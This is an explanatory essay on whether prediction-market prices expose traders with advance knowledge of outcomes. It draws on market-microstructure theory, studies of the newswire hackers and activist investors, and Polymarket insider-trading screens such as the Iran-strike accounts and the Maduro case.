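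With the same $0.30 contract, step-by-step buying and two days to trade, a trader who knows the outcome earns more by stopping below $1 on the first day. Overnight the price loses 60 percent of the day's rise above $0.30, and the next morning there are again 100 contracts on offer for every cent. Buying up to $1 on the first day makes $2,450. The second day then opens at $0.58, and buying up to $1 again adds $882, for a total of $3,332. Stopping at $0.80 on the first day makes only $2,250, but the second day then opens at $0.50, and buying up to $1 adds $1,250, for a total of $3,500. The last 2,000 contracts on the first day would have earned $200 but reduced the second day's profit by $368.

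If the market stayed open for a month on these terms, the trader's best plan would be to stop buying once the price reached $0.80 every day except the last. The price would stay between $0.50 and $0.80 until the last day, even though a trader who was certain of the outcome was buying every day.

Holding back earns the trader more here because the price falls only partway back to $0.30 each night. If it fell all the way back, today's buying wouldn't raise tomorrow's price, and the trader would make the most by buying until the price reached $1 each day. If it didn't fall at all, the trader would make $2,450 in total however the purchases were spread.

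Kyle also considers markets that become deeper, meaning that it takes more contracts to move the price. An insider who expects this has a reason to "save" the information for later, and may even begin by trading against it. Suppose that twice as many contracts will be on offer tomorrow at every price, and that tomorrow's price starts where today's ends. A trader who knows that the answer is Yes could wait until tomorrow, buy until the price rises from $0.30 to $1, and make $4,900. Or the trader could sell 3,000 contracts today, taking the price from $0.30 to zero and losing $2,550, then buy 20,000 tomorrow as the price rises from zero to $1, making $10,000, for a net profit of $7,450. Market makers who anticipated this would not offer such terms, and in Kyle's continuous equilibrium the depth never changes. But the people making offers on a small prediction market may not have anticipated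 it.

### A market run by a formula

Some prediction markets, including many that companies run for their employees, have a computer program as the market maker. The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson invented. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p earns

b × ln(p/p₀) if the event happens, and b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't,

where b is a number that the operator chooses. A larger b means a deeper market and a larger possible loss for the operator, who pays for it all. If the event happens, a trader who moved the price from $0.30 to $0.65 earns 0.77b, and one who moved it to $0.99 earns 1.19b. The most that anyone could earn from that starting point is 1.20b.

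Kyle's reason for going slowly doesn't apply here. Moving the price in ten small steps pays as much as moving it in one, because the logarithms add up. The program also doesn't react to signs that a trader is informed. As Bossaerts and colleagues note, it treats orders from all traders identically. A lone trader who knows the outcome therefore has no reason to stop short of $0.99, except perhaps a lack of money. In the markets Bossaerts and colleagues ran, b was 150 and each participant started with 1,000 points. Moving the price from $0.30 to $0.65 would cost 104 points and earn a profit of 116. Going on to $0.99 would cost another 533 points and add only 63 to the profit. In four other sets of markets, where budgets were much tighter, traders didn't push prices as far towards their beliefs.

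When there are other traders in the market, a trader who knows the outcome again has a reason to hide it, because the others may respond to a misleading price. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, worked out when traders have an incentive to bluff by betting against their own information and later profiting from those they misled.

In one example, Alice and Bob each see the result of their own coin toss, and a contract pays out if both coins land heads. With fair coins, the price starts at $0.25. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. If Alice has tails, she knows the contract will pay nothing. She can trade honestly, which takes the price to zero and earns her 0.29b, or she can bluff by raising the price to $0.50 as if she had heads, which loses her 0.41b. If Bob has heads, he then raises the price to $0.75, and Alice earns 1.39b by pushing it down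 to zero. If Bob has tails, he takes the price to zero himself, and Alice has nothing more to earn. After subtracting the initial loss, the bluff earns 0.29b on average, the same as the honest trade.

Chen and colleagues solved a version in which Alice must begin by either trading honestly or pretending to have heads. In equilibrium, when Alice has tails, she bluffs one time in three. If she never bluffed, Bob would treat a price of $0.50 as proof that she had heads, and bluffing would become very profitable. In this version, then, a trader who knows the outcome of an inert event sometimes begins by moving the price the wrong way.

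Bluffing is a problem when traders' information is independent and jointly determines the outcome, as the coins do, but not when the outcome is already settled and each trader has separate evidence of it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a batch of products made from either good or bad materials. Within a month, one in a hundred products breaks if the materials are good, and one in ten if they are bad. Each customer knows only whether their own product has broken. In such markets, it is an equilibrium for every trader to bet honestly at the first opportunity, and it is the only equilibrium as long as the evidence is informative.

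A trader who always knows the outcome can collect the most that the market-making program could ever pay out by moving the price straight to the correct value. Bluffing, by first pushing the price the wrong way, could earn more only if other traders lost money on average, and traders who understood the strategy would stay out of the market. But traders who didn't know that somebody knew the outcome might well treat a false price as evidence, and bluffing could then be profitable.

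### Several traders who know

Competition removes much of an insider's reason to wait. Kyle's lone insider can leave some profit for later auctions, but an insider with rivals can expect them to take it first. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, modeled several insiders with the same information in a series of auctions like Kyle's. The insiders traded aggressively, and the price quickly reflected most of what they knew. As the time between auctions approached zero, the price reflected all of their information immediately.

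The single auction at $0.30 shows the same effect on a small scale. A lone trader who knows that the event will happen would take the price only to $0.65 and make $1,225. Two such traders would each order 2,333 contracts, taking the price to about $0.77, and make $544 each. Nine would take the price to $0.93 and make $49 each.

For competition to push the price all the way, the rivals must know the same thing. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen studied traders with independent pieces of information in a market that uses the logarithmic scoring rule. In every equilibrium they found, a trader whose last chance to trade comes after another's reveals nothing until the other has finished trading, so traders compete to trade late.

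Time travellers with the same record of outcomes would be rivals like those Holden and Subrahmanyam describe. Gans's argument that somebody from further in the future will always try to get there first therefore supports Awad's prediction of extreme prices at the opening. But Awad's proof is meant to work with a single traveller, who returns to every moment at which the price is still below $1. This traveller has no competitors and keeps all the profits, so would notice that one visit was making the next less profitable.

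### When nobody will sell

The discussion so far has assumed that someone is always willing to sell. But a seller who knows that the buyer knows the outcome makes a mistake by selling at any price below $1, since the buyer will want the contract only if it is going to pay out. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a general version of this in *Information, trade and common knowledge*. Suppose that traders dislike risk, have already made every trade they wanted for other reasons, and agree on how to interpret evidence, and that some of them then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone involved finds a proposed trade acceptable (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), no trade takes place, because the other side's willingness to trade is a reason to refuse.

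Milgrom and Stokey give the example of two people offered an even bet of one dollar. Each has evidence that gives them a two-thirds chance of winning, so both would naively accept. But each can work out that the other would refuse in certain circumstances, so the other's acceptance is evidence about who will win, and this changes when each should accept. In the end they bet only in the one case where the chances are even, and if they dislike risk at all, they never bet.

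The price can still move without any trading. Milgrom and Stokey show that there is always an equilibrium in which it changes to reflect everything the traders collectively know. Other equilibria may reveal less. So if the other traders know that someone knows the outcome, the price might go straight to $1 without that person earning anything. On a real exchange, the sellers might instead withdraw their offers, leaving $0.30 as the last traded price.

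People do trade on prediction markets, so some of the theorem's assumptions must fail there. The insider in Kyle's model profits from noise traders' losses, and under the logarithmic rule the operator takes the loss. Many traders on Kalshi lose money, particularly those who buy very cheap contracts. Still, the theorem gives a trader who knows the outcome another reason to hide that knowledge, even when the event is inert, because people who suspect it may refuse to sell.

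### What full revelation requires

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) gives the most general guarantee. Critics had objected that Kyle considered only linear strategies, and had built a model in which a large informed trader sometimes reveals no information. Ostrovsky studied a market with noise traders and competitive market makers, as in Kyle's model, and one with a scoring rule. In both, if one trader knows the value, the price converges to it by the end of trading in every equilibrium, linear or not. If the price stayed wrong, the trader could make a worthwhile profit in some late round and would take it.

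When several people each know part of the answer, whether the price converges to it depends on the contract. Suppose a contract pays $1 if Alice's coin and Bob's coin match, and each sees only their own coin. Both think the chance of a match is one half, so the price can stay at $0.50 forever, although together they know the answer. Ostrovsky calls such contracts non-separable and proves that prices always converge for separable ones, such as a contract that pays if both coins land heads. This result is more fragile than the one for a single trader. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) note that a small change in what traders know can make a separable contract non-separable. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, in theory and in an experiment, that prices of separable contracts can fail to converge when traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that kind of uncertainty.

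Ostrovsky's guarantee has conditions, even for a lone trader who knows everything. Somebody must keep taking the other side at every price short of the true value. The trader must also have enough money, because the price might never reach the true value if the trader's largest possible order became tiny compared with the noise. Finally, the rounds of trading must continue, since an early announcement of the outcome can come before the price reaches the true value.

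These conditions ensure that the price is right by the end, but Awad's test is about the opening price. For that price to be extreme, the trader must also have rivals with the same information, or sellers must leave their offers in place however much somebody buys. Otherwise, an opening price of $0.30 doesn't rule out a trader who already knows the outcome but is in no hurry to trade. To detect that trader, one would look at the price in the last hours before the news.

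## What prices did when traders are known to have held the news

To test whether prices reveal informed trading, researchers need evidence of who was informed that is independent of prices. Court records and disclosure rules provide this evidence for two groups of stock-market traders. One group bought stolen press releases and had a few hours to trade on them. The other group were activist investors, who buy a large stake in a company to change how it is run and could spread their purchases over weeks.

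### Stolen earnings news

US companies usually publish their earnings after the stock market closes at 4 p.m., but they send their press releases several hours earlier to a newswire, a company that distributes them. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into the three largest newswires and sold unpublished releases to traders, some of whom sent "shopping lists" of the companies they wanted. The traders bought or sold in the afternoon, before the news came out, and made more than $100 million in total. Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price revelation from insider trading*, used the thefts as a natural experiment.

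A company typically uses only one newswire, and the hackers had access to different newswires at different times. They could read Marketwired's releases from 2010 to the end of 2013, PR Newswire's on and off until 2012, and Business Wire's for half of 2015. The same company's news might therefore be exposed in one quarter and safe in another. The comparison group is the announcements that went through these newswires while the hackers had no access. *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (2026), a set of lecture slides on the finished paper, gives a total of 43,687 announcements. The exposed companies were smaller on average, but this difference disappears in comparisons of each company with itself at other times. Their earnings were no more surprising than other companies' earnings.

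Akey and colleagues measured the surprise as actual earnings per share minus the analysts' median forecast, divided by the share price. If the traders had already pushed the price towards its new level by 4 p.m., it should have moved less overnight, and it did. A surprise worth 1 percent of the share price normally moved the price by about 1.44 percent overnight, but only by about 1.20 percent when the hackers had access. The reduction is between 15 and 17 percent, depending on the statistical controls. The response to the wording of the press release fell by a similar amount.

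The timing of price movements also points to the hackers. Companies generally uploaded their releases in the late morning or early afternoon. In a 2019 draft, *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, Akey and colleagues found that afternoon price movements predicted the coming surprise nearly three times as strongly when the hackers had access. Morning movements showed no such difference.

### Why one account says 15 percent and another 50

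According to a University of Toronto press release, *Newswire hacker case reveals how traders with private information make choices*, prices had already incorporated "up to 50 percent" of the news, much more than 15 percent. Both numbers come from the finished paper, but they cover different sets of announcements. The 15 percent is an average over every announcement the hackers could have read, including those nobody traded on. The 50 percent is the highest estimate for announcements on which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, reported illegal trades.

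Akey and colleagues know of 724 announcements that the ring traded on, and it probably traded on many more. If half the news reached the price early when the ring traded, and none did when it didn't, an average of 15 percent would mean that the ring traded on three in ten of the exposed announcements.

The 15 percent therefore understates what happened when the ring actually traded, and the 50 percent probably overstates it, because the ring preferred large surprises and the SEC had reason to choose cases it could prove. The SEC also found suspects partly with algorithms that searched for price movements before announcements, so trades that didn't move the price were less likely to end up in its files.

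Even in the SEC's cases, the price could stay far from the level it reached after the news. Shares in Align Technology traded between $43 and $46 on the day the ring bought them in October 2013, and closed at $57.98 the next day. Edwards Lifesciences traded between $82.50 and $86 on the day the ring bet against it, and then fell to $64.60. For both stocks, at most about a fifth of the total move came before the news.

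### Which measures picked up the hackers

Economists have several measures that are supposed to rise when informed traders are active. Many start from the spread, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling. Suppose the midpoint of that gap is $10.00, a buyer pays $10.05, and five minutes later the midpoint is $10.03. The buyer paid 5 cents over the original midpoint. The midpoint's 3-cent rise counts as the trade's price impact, and the seller keeps the other 2 cents. The effective spread is twice the 5 cents, and the realized spread is twice the 2 cents.

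The 2019 draft reports that volume and spread measures detected the hackers and that order-flow measures did not. The final results are similar, but the labels have changed. In the draft's summary, "order flow" mainly meant order imbalance, the difference between buying and selling pressure, which didn't rise in the final results either. The order-flow measures in the later slides also include share volume, option volume and turnover, which all rose. "Spread measures" is also too broad, because effective and realized spreads rose but quoted spreads and price impact showed no clear change.

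Order imbalance may have stayed flat because professional traders both bought and sold, ending the day with almost no net position. In the Align and Edwards cases, total volume rose by far more than the known members of the ring traded. Akey and colleagues suggest that professionals noticed the activity and traded in the same direction. But Akey said in Bloomberg's *The market knew about the press release hackers before the cops* that the researchers couldn't be certain traders recognized insider trading. Traders had probably noticed unusual volume and may have believed that somebody knew more than they did.

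These effects were also small. Volume was about 3.5 percent higher when the hackers had access, and the effective spread rose by 3 percent of a standard deviation. Differences of this size are visible in an average over thousands of announcements, but nobody could use them to pick out one exposed company on one afternoon. The SEC's algorithms helped end the scheme after more than five years, as did the arrest in Mexico of one of the hackers.

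### Activists who chose their days

In the 1990s and 2000s, US law required anyone who acquired more than 5 percent of a company's shares and wanted to influence its management to disclose the stake within ten days. The disclosure form, Schedule 13D, had to list the investor's trades over the previous 60 days. *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) used these lists to identify the days on which an informed trader was buying. The final sample has 3,126 filings from 1994 to 2010, according to a digest with the same title (Jadhav, 2016).

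The activists' information was valuable, since the shares beat the market by about 6 percent from ten days before the filing to one day after it. Their purchases also moved prices. On days when the activists bought, they accounted for about a quarter of the trading, and the shares rose 0.64 percent relative to the market, compared with a fall of 0.04 percent on other days.

Market makers face adverse selection, the risk that the person they trade with knows more than they do. Measures of this risk fell when activists were buying, although one would expect them to rise. The figures for activists below come from Collin-Dufresne and Fos's slides for *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices* (2016). Kyle's λ is an estimate of the price impact in Kyle's model.

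| Measure | When hackers had access, compared with other times | When activists bought, compared with other days |
|---|---|---|
| Trading activity | Volume 3.5% higher | 1.91% of all shares traded, up from 0.77% |
| Effective spread | Higher by 3% of a standard deviation | 1.45%, down from 1.55% |
| Realized spread | Higher by 4% of a standard deviation | 0.81%, down from 0.89% |
| Five-minute price impact | No clear change | 0.60%, down from 0.64% |
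| Kyle's λ (in millionths) | No clear change | 14.3, down from 20.2 |

One cause of the low readings is that activists bought on days when the shares were easy to trade. In Kyle's model, noise trading lowers the price impact, so an insider buys more in busy periods, though Fos explains that the insider never buys so much that the price impact rises again. Activists were also more likely to buy when trading was heavy across the whole stock market, which they could hardly have caused. This suggests that they responded to easy trading conditions, rather than creating them by attracting other traders.

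In a draft of the activist study, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012) describe how the investor Carl Icahn's fund bought 49.4 million shares of Chesapeake Energy at an average of $15.70, trading on only 18 days in the two months before it disclosed its stake. A common measure of illiquidity, which divides the size of the day's price change by the dollar volume, was 38 percent lower on those days than on the others. In the month after the disclosure, the shares averaged $17.52.

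The other cause is that activists often used limit orders, which wait in the market at a fixed price until someone accepts them. An activist whose $9.95 offer is accepted when the midpoint is $10.00 earns part of the spread instead of paying it. Trading records don't show which side started a trade, so researchers usually infer it from the price and treat a trade below the midpoint as started by the seller. Collin-Dufresne and Fos matched known activist purchases to the market records and found that the standard method had often labelled them as sales. If prices rise while informed buyers appear to be selling, the estimated price impact will be too low.

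The hackers' customers couldn't wait for a busy day, because their information would be public by the evening. Chabakauri, Fos and Jiang point out that an activist's deadline is largely self-imposed. In *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, Ahern found the same contrast among illegal insider trades. Order imbalance and the effective spread reliably rose with insider trading when the information was short-lived, but none of the standard measures worked when it was long-lived. Order imbalance didn't detect the hackers, so only the effective spread worked in both studies of short-lived information.

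Deadlines may not explain everything. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2016), in *Chasing Private Information*, studied 3,586 trades based on inside information and found much the same patterns whether or not the insiders had delayed. They also found that option markets generally gave a stronger signal than share markets, so someone who watches only the share price may miss the stronger signal.

### How much a quiet price proves

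A price that doesn't move is some evidence against informed trading, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance an informed trader is active in a contract, and that informed trading causes a visible price move 40 percent of the time and ordinary trading 5 percent of the time. If the price doesn't move, the chance that an informed trader is active falls from 10 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. Neither stock-market study estimated the numbers assumed here.

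Out of 1,000 such contracts, 100 have an informed trader, and the price stays quiet in 60 of them. It also stays quiet in 855 of the other 900. The probability that a contract with a quiet price has an informed trader is therefore

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.060 / 0.915 ≈ 6.6 percent.

The lack of a visible price move lowers the probability that the contract has an informed trader only from 10 percent to 6.6 percent. A visible move would have raised it to 47 percent, since 40 of the 85 contracts with a visible move have an informed trader.

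The result depends mostly on how often informed trading visibly moves the price. If it did so 95 percent of the time, the absence of a visible move would lower the probability of informed trading to 0.6 percent. If the trader bought so carefully that the price visibly moved only 10 percent of the time, the probability would still be 9.5 percent. Awad's argument about time travellers effectively assumes 100 percent, in which case a single price without a visible move would be conclusive evidence against informed trading.

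A quiet price is even weaker evidence that nobody knows the outcome, because people who know it may not trade. If only half of them do, and the other figures stay the same, a quiet price lowers the probability that somebody knows from 10 percent to 8.3 percent. The hackers, for example, had access to about 9,000 press releases but are known to have traded on only 724 announcements.

Quiet prices across many contracts can be strong evidence against informed trading. Suppose there is a 10 percent probability that one informed trader is active in ten contracts, and that this trading would have an independent 40 percent chance of visibly moving each price. If all ten prices stay quiet, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. If the chance of a visible move is only 10 percent per contract, it falls to 3.7 percent. The chances may not be independent, though, because a trader who can hide in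 one market can probably hide in the next.

Worse, the activist study suggests that a measure can move the wrong way. Suppose an investigator looks for days with unusually high price impact, and these make up 5 percent of ordinary days but only 3 percent of the days when informed traders buy, because those traders choose days when trading is easy. If the investigator starts with a 10 percent suspicion that informed traders bought on a given day, finding normal price impact would raise it to 10.2 percent.

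### From shares to binary contracts

Someone who reads an earnings release early still has to guess how investors will react. *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, a study of traders who used stolen press releases between 2011 and 2015, found that they made large profits overall but had only mixed success across more than 1,000 announcements. By contrast, a trader who knows how a binary contract will end knows exactly what it will pay and can bet more confidently, which should make the trading more visible.

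The final price of a binary contract is also easier to interpret. Akey and colleagues needed analysts' forecasts and a large comparison group to estimate how much of the news had reached the share price. If a contract starts at $0.30 and ends at $1, the full rise is $0.70, so 15 percent of it brings the price to $0.405 and 50 percent brings it to $0.65. A rise to $0.40 would hardly stand out in most prediction markets, but a rise to $0.65 might.

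Prediction markets are much smaller than the market for a large company's shares, so an order of a given size should move the price further. But informed traders may ignore small markets. In the 2019 draft, the hackers' effect on prices appeared only in companies with at least five analyst forecasts and in those with high institutional ownership, whose shares tend to be easier to trade. The effect may have been absent elsewhere because the ring wasn't interested in those companies.

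Bad news is easier to trade on in a prediction market than in the stock market, because a trader can buy No. To profit from a falling share price, a trader usually has to borrow shares and sell them, which can be difficult. Akey and colleagues suggest that this is why, among smaller companies, they saw prices drift before good news but not before bad news.

The activists also differ from a trader with outcome information because much of what they knew was their own plan. The shares became more valuable because the activists intended to intervene, which required a large stake, whereas someone who bets on an earthquake can't cause it. The activists' methods of hiding would still work on an exchange with limit orders and days of heavy trading, provided there was time to use them. The hackers are therefore the better guide to an inflation contract on the afternoon before the announcement, and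 the activists are the better guide to a contract with months left to run.

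## Finding informed accounts on Polymarket

The United States and Israel struck Iran on February 28, 2026. Polymarket had a contract that paid $1 if the US struck by the end of that day. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir describe six newly created accounts that bought Yes in the hours before the strike, at prices as low as 10 cents, and together made about $1.2 million. One of them, "Magamyman", placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17 percent chance, and made about $553,000. According to *Whether Is Not When*, the same contract had stood at 20 cents a week earlier, so someone who watched only the price would have had little reason to suspect insider trading. Nobody has proved that these accounts belonged to insiders.

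The low price did not mean that traders thought a strike unlikely. A week before it happened, a contract on a strike by March 31 cost 63 cents and one on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Traders expected a strike, but not that week. *Whether Is Not When* uses such prices to split a trader's profit into a part from knowing whether an event will happen and a part from knowing when. If a strike by December had a 75 percent chance and a strike by February 28 had a 20 percent chance, then the chance that a strike would come by February 28, if it came at all, was 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. The 80-cent profit on a contract bought at 20 cents is then

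0.27 × (1 − 0.75) + (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.07 + 0.73.

About 73 of the 80 cents came from being right about the date, which someone who had seen a military timetable would know.

### The Maduro contract

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, in the early hours of January 3, 2026. In April, prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army soldier, with using classified information to bet on the operation. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that Van Dyke helped plan and carry out the raid, opened a Polymarket account around December 26, and, three days after the capture, asked Polymarket to delete it, falsely claiming he had lost access to the account's email address.

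The indictment alleges a stake of about $33,934, spread over 13 trades from December 27 to January 2, and a profit of about $409,881, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026). (The Justice Department's press release gives $33,034 and dates the last bet to January 26, which can't be right, because the raid was over by then.) The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, also filed a civil complaint. It alleges that the largest bet, more than 436,000 contracts on Maduro losing power by January 31, made a profit of more than $404,000, according to Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market*. Those contracts therefore cost about $32,000, or 7 cents each. If the allegations are true, someone who knew about the raid bought for a week at prices that implied, on average, about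 a 7 percent chance that Maduro would lose power by January 31.

Even then, Van Dyke would have been an informed trader who didn't know the outcome, because commanders can cancel a raid and a raid can fail. Awad's time traveller has no such doubts and could sensibly stake more.

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet found that he traded on classified information. Jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7, 2026, in what ABC News calls the first insider-trading trial involving a prediction market. The defence tried to get the case dismissed by arguing that the contracts are not swaps, a type of derivative that federal commodities law covers. That attempt failed, but whether the contracts are swaps remains an open question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

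### Screening accounts for suspicious bets

Polymarket's public ledger links every trade to a wallet, so researchers can examine individual accounts as well as prices. A new account that puts all its money on one contract and stops trading after the payout will stand out, even if it hardly moved the price.

Mitts and Ofir searched more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for suspicious trading. They gave a score to each pair of a wallet and a market, rather than to each wallet, because an insider may know about one event and nothing else. Five signals count towards the score:

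- the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets;
- its size compared with the same trader's other bets;
- how profitable it was;
- how soon before the event the trader placed it;
- how far the trader kept to one side of the market.

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9 percent of the time. Mitts and Ofir estimate their unusual profits at about $143 million, or roughly $680 a pair, far less than the bets on Iran made. The best-known cases involve more than military secrets. One trader made over $1 million on Google's annual search rankings, and another bought contracts on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it.

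Profitability is one of the five signals, so the screen would produce a high win rate even if the traders knew nothing. Suppose 1,000 people who know nothing each bet at 50 cents, and 500 of them win. If a screen flags all 500 winners and 215 of the losers, the flagged group has a win rate of 69.9 percent. Mitts and Ofir checked their result with a permutation test, which reshuffles the data to estimate what chance alone would produce, and the actual win rate was more than 60 standard deviations higher. But the test corrects for the selection of winners only if each reshuffled dataset goes through the same screen. The number of standard deviations is also high largely because there are so many pairs. If the pairs were independent, a gap of less than seven percentage points would be enough to reach 60.

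Mitts and Ofir say the $143 million is almost certainly a lower bound, because the screen covers only purchases, leaves out positions below $500 and misses traders who keep their bets small. But it is a lower bound on insiders' profits only if most of the flagged profits came from inside information. They acknowledge that some flagged trades may be coincidences, or part of a larger strategy whose other bets lost money.

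### Separating skill from luck

Gómez-Cram and colleagues tested whether accounts were skilled or lucky, using the records of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method, sign randomization, which keeps an account's choice of events and the size, price and timing of every trade, but decides at random whether the account bought or sold. All the trades on one event switch direction together, since they usually belong to one plan. An account counts as a "skilled winner" if fewer than 5 percent of 10,000 such reruns did as well as its real trades.

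Suppose an account places equal bets at 50 cents on ten events and wins nine. Someone choosing sides at random would win at least nine about 1 percent of the time (11 in 1,024), so the account passes. With eight wins, the figure is 5.5 percent, and the account fails.

An account that has bet on only one event cannot pass the test. Reversing its trades turns the profit into an equal loss, so half the reruns match the real result, whether the profit was $5 or $500,000. The test covers only accounts that traded on at least ten events, so it excludes anyone who opened an account just to bet on a single raid.

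The test classed 3.14 percent of accounts as skilled. This share is weak evidence by itself, because up to 5 percent of accounts could pass by luck if nobody had any skill. The repeat results are stronger evidence: 44 percent of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on another. Luck would not produce that, so some accounts do have a lasting advantage.

That advantage need not be inside information. Nechepurenko points out that the test can't distinguish a trader who is good at pricing basketball contracts from one who regularly sees classified plans. The trader may not even know more than other people about the events. Della Vedova found, by contrast, that automated traders profit from execution, meaning how and at what price they trade, rather than from information. Sign randomization could easily misclassify these profits as foresight. A program that buys Yes at 48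 cents and No at 48 cents makes 4 cents whatever happens, and the reversed trades lose 4 cents. If it does this on ten events, only one rerun in 1,024 will match its profit. Gómez-Cram and colleagues put market makers in a separate category, but that category includes only 0.1 percent of accounts, and programs outside it may profit in the same way.

They looked for possible insiders with a separate rule, which flagged 1,950 accounts that had opened recently, concentrated their trading on one event, become inactive after the payout, and exceeded certain thresholds for volume and profit. These criteria fit the suspected Iran accounts much better than the skill test does, but Nechepurenko notes that nobody has measured how many of the 1,950 are insiders.

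### Measuring how early the price moved

Another method returns to the price but asks how much of its movement came too early. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines the Information Leakage Score of a contract as

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

If a contract opens at $0.30, trades at $0.65 just before the first public report, and pays $1, the score is 0.35/0.70 = 0.5, meaning that half of the price move came before the report. The score is near 0 if almost none of the move came before the report and near 1 if almost all of it did.

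A contract can score high without a leak. One that opens at $0.94, rises to $0.996 and pays $1 scores 0.93, although its price moved less than six cents. Nechepurenko therefore uses the score only for contracts that open between $0.10 and $0.90. Good public information can also produce a high score. A contract on an interest-rate cut that the central bank has signalled might open at $0.50 and reach $0.95 the day before the announcement, for a score of 0.9.

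The score works less well for contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline, which make up 87.5 percent of the documented cases of suspected insider trading. If the event never happens, there is no news to measure from. If it does, the score can be misleading because the price normally falls as the deadline approaches.

Suppose a contract on a military strike within 30 days opens at $0.30, and the strike is equally likely on each day that it hasn't yet happened. With five days left, the fair price is

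1 − 0.70^(5/30) ≈ $0.058.

If the strike comes then, the score is (0.058 − 0.30)/0.70, or about −0.35. The price fell only because days passed without a strike, but the negative score makes it look as if traders were moving away from the truth. Even if insiders had bought until the price reached $0.20, more than three times its fair value, the score would be negative, at −0.14.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, corrects for this by comparing the price before the news with the price expected at that date, rather than with the opening price. The score for the insiders in the example is then (0.20 − 0.058)/0.70, or about 0.20. This correction works only if the expected decline is right, and a model that assumes a constant daily chance doesn't adjust when troops start to gather.

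Nechepurenko could compute the score for only 88 of the 12,708 markets in which insider trading seemed plausible, and only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when the assumed time of the event changed. One Iran contract scored 0.113 when the event time came from news reports and −0.331 when it came from the contract's settlement. Only one of 32 markets with documented suspicions of insider trading gave a usable score. That market, on US approval of Bitcoin funds, scored 0.012, which indicates almost no leakage. In 14 of the others, the question used words such as "strike" or "custody" that left it unclear what counted as the event.

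### Longshot bets on military action

A simpler method is to screen for large bets on unlikely outcomes. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers 66,425 "longshot" bets, in which a wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Overall, 14 percent of these bets won, but the figure was 23.5 percent in election markets and 52 percent in military and defence markets. If the prices were fair, at most 35 percent would be expected to win.

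Traders may simply have underestimated the chance of war. The Collective gives a similar innocent reason for successful longshots, which is that traders underestimated Donald Trump's chances in 2024. The bets are also far from independent. Before the US strike on Iran in June 2025, traders placed 19 longshot bets on contracts for a strike by that Saturday, Sunday or Monday, and the single strike on Saturday made all 19 win. A few such surprises can raise the win rate substantially.

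The timing of those 19 bets is harder to explain as a general mistake about the risk of war. Most came in the last hours before the strike, and eight wallets made $1.8 million from them. Traders placed only one longshot bet on a strike by Thursday or by Friday, and those contracts lost.

In August 2026 the Collective tried to separate likely insiders from professional gamblers. Its *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* defines an "Orca" as a wallet that bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75 percent of its longshots. The Collective found 152 Orcas in military markets, with winnings of more than $8 million. More than half had placed their first longshot within two days of opening an account. The Reuters journalist Gillison reported that the Orcas' average win rate was 97.2 percent, but wallets need a high win rate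 to count as Orcas, so this is not separate evidence that they had inside information.

An account that makes only one bet can easily have a perfect record by luck. If 10,000 people each place one bet with a 14 percent chance of winning, about 1,400 will have perfect records. In the Collective's April study, 11 percent of longshot bettors won at least nine-tenths of their bets in markets on outcomes that the general public decides, such as elections, where few of them could have had inside information. The share was 18 percent in markets on outcomes that small groups decide, such as armies and central banks. If luck is equally common in both kinds of market, it accounts for about 11 of every 18 near-perfect records in the small-group markets.

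### How often the screens are right

To measure how often a screen is right, researchers need accounts that they already know belong to insiders or to non-insiders. Nechepurenko estimates that there are only 10 to 30 high-confidence cases on Polymarket over two years. Even a very accurate screen could mostly flag innocent people. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 1.72 million accounts that Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied, it would produce about 17,000 false alarms.

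Van Dyke's case, the only one involving these suspects to have reached a US trial, provides one check on the two screens if the allegations are true. The rule that Gómez-Cram and colleagues use for possible insiders flagged three accounts in the Maduro markets, and the leading account's profit matched the figure in the indictment to the dollar. The Orca screen missed Van Dyke because, Gillison reports, the soldier built up the position more slowly. One correct match is also little evidence about the other 1,949 accounts.

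Polymarket's own referrals offer some support for the Collective's findings. The Washington Examiner's *Polymarket flags dozens of military insider trading cases to DOJ* reports that the company had sent dozens of accounts to the Justice Department before the Collective published its findings in August, including accounts that the Collective later identified. But a referral is only a suspicion, and the company may have relied on the same signs as the Collective, such as new accounts and improbable wins.

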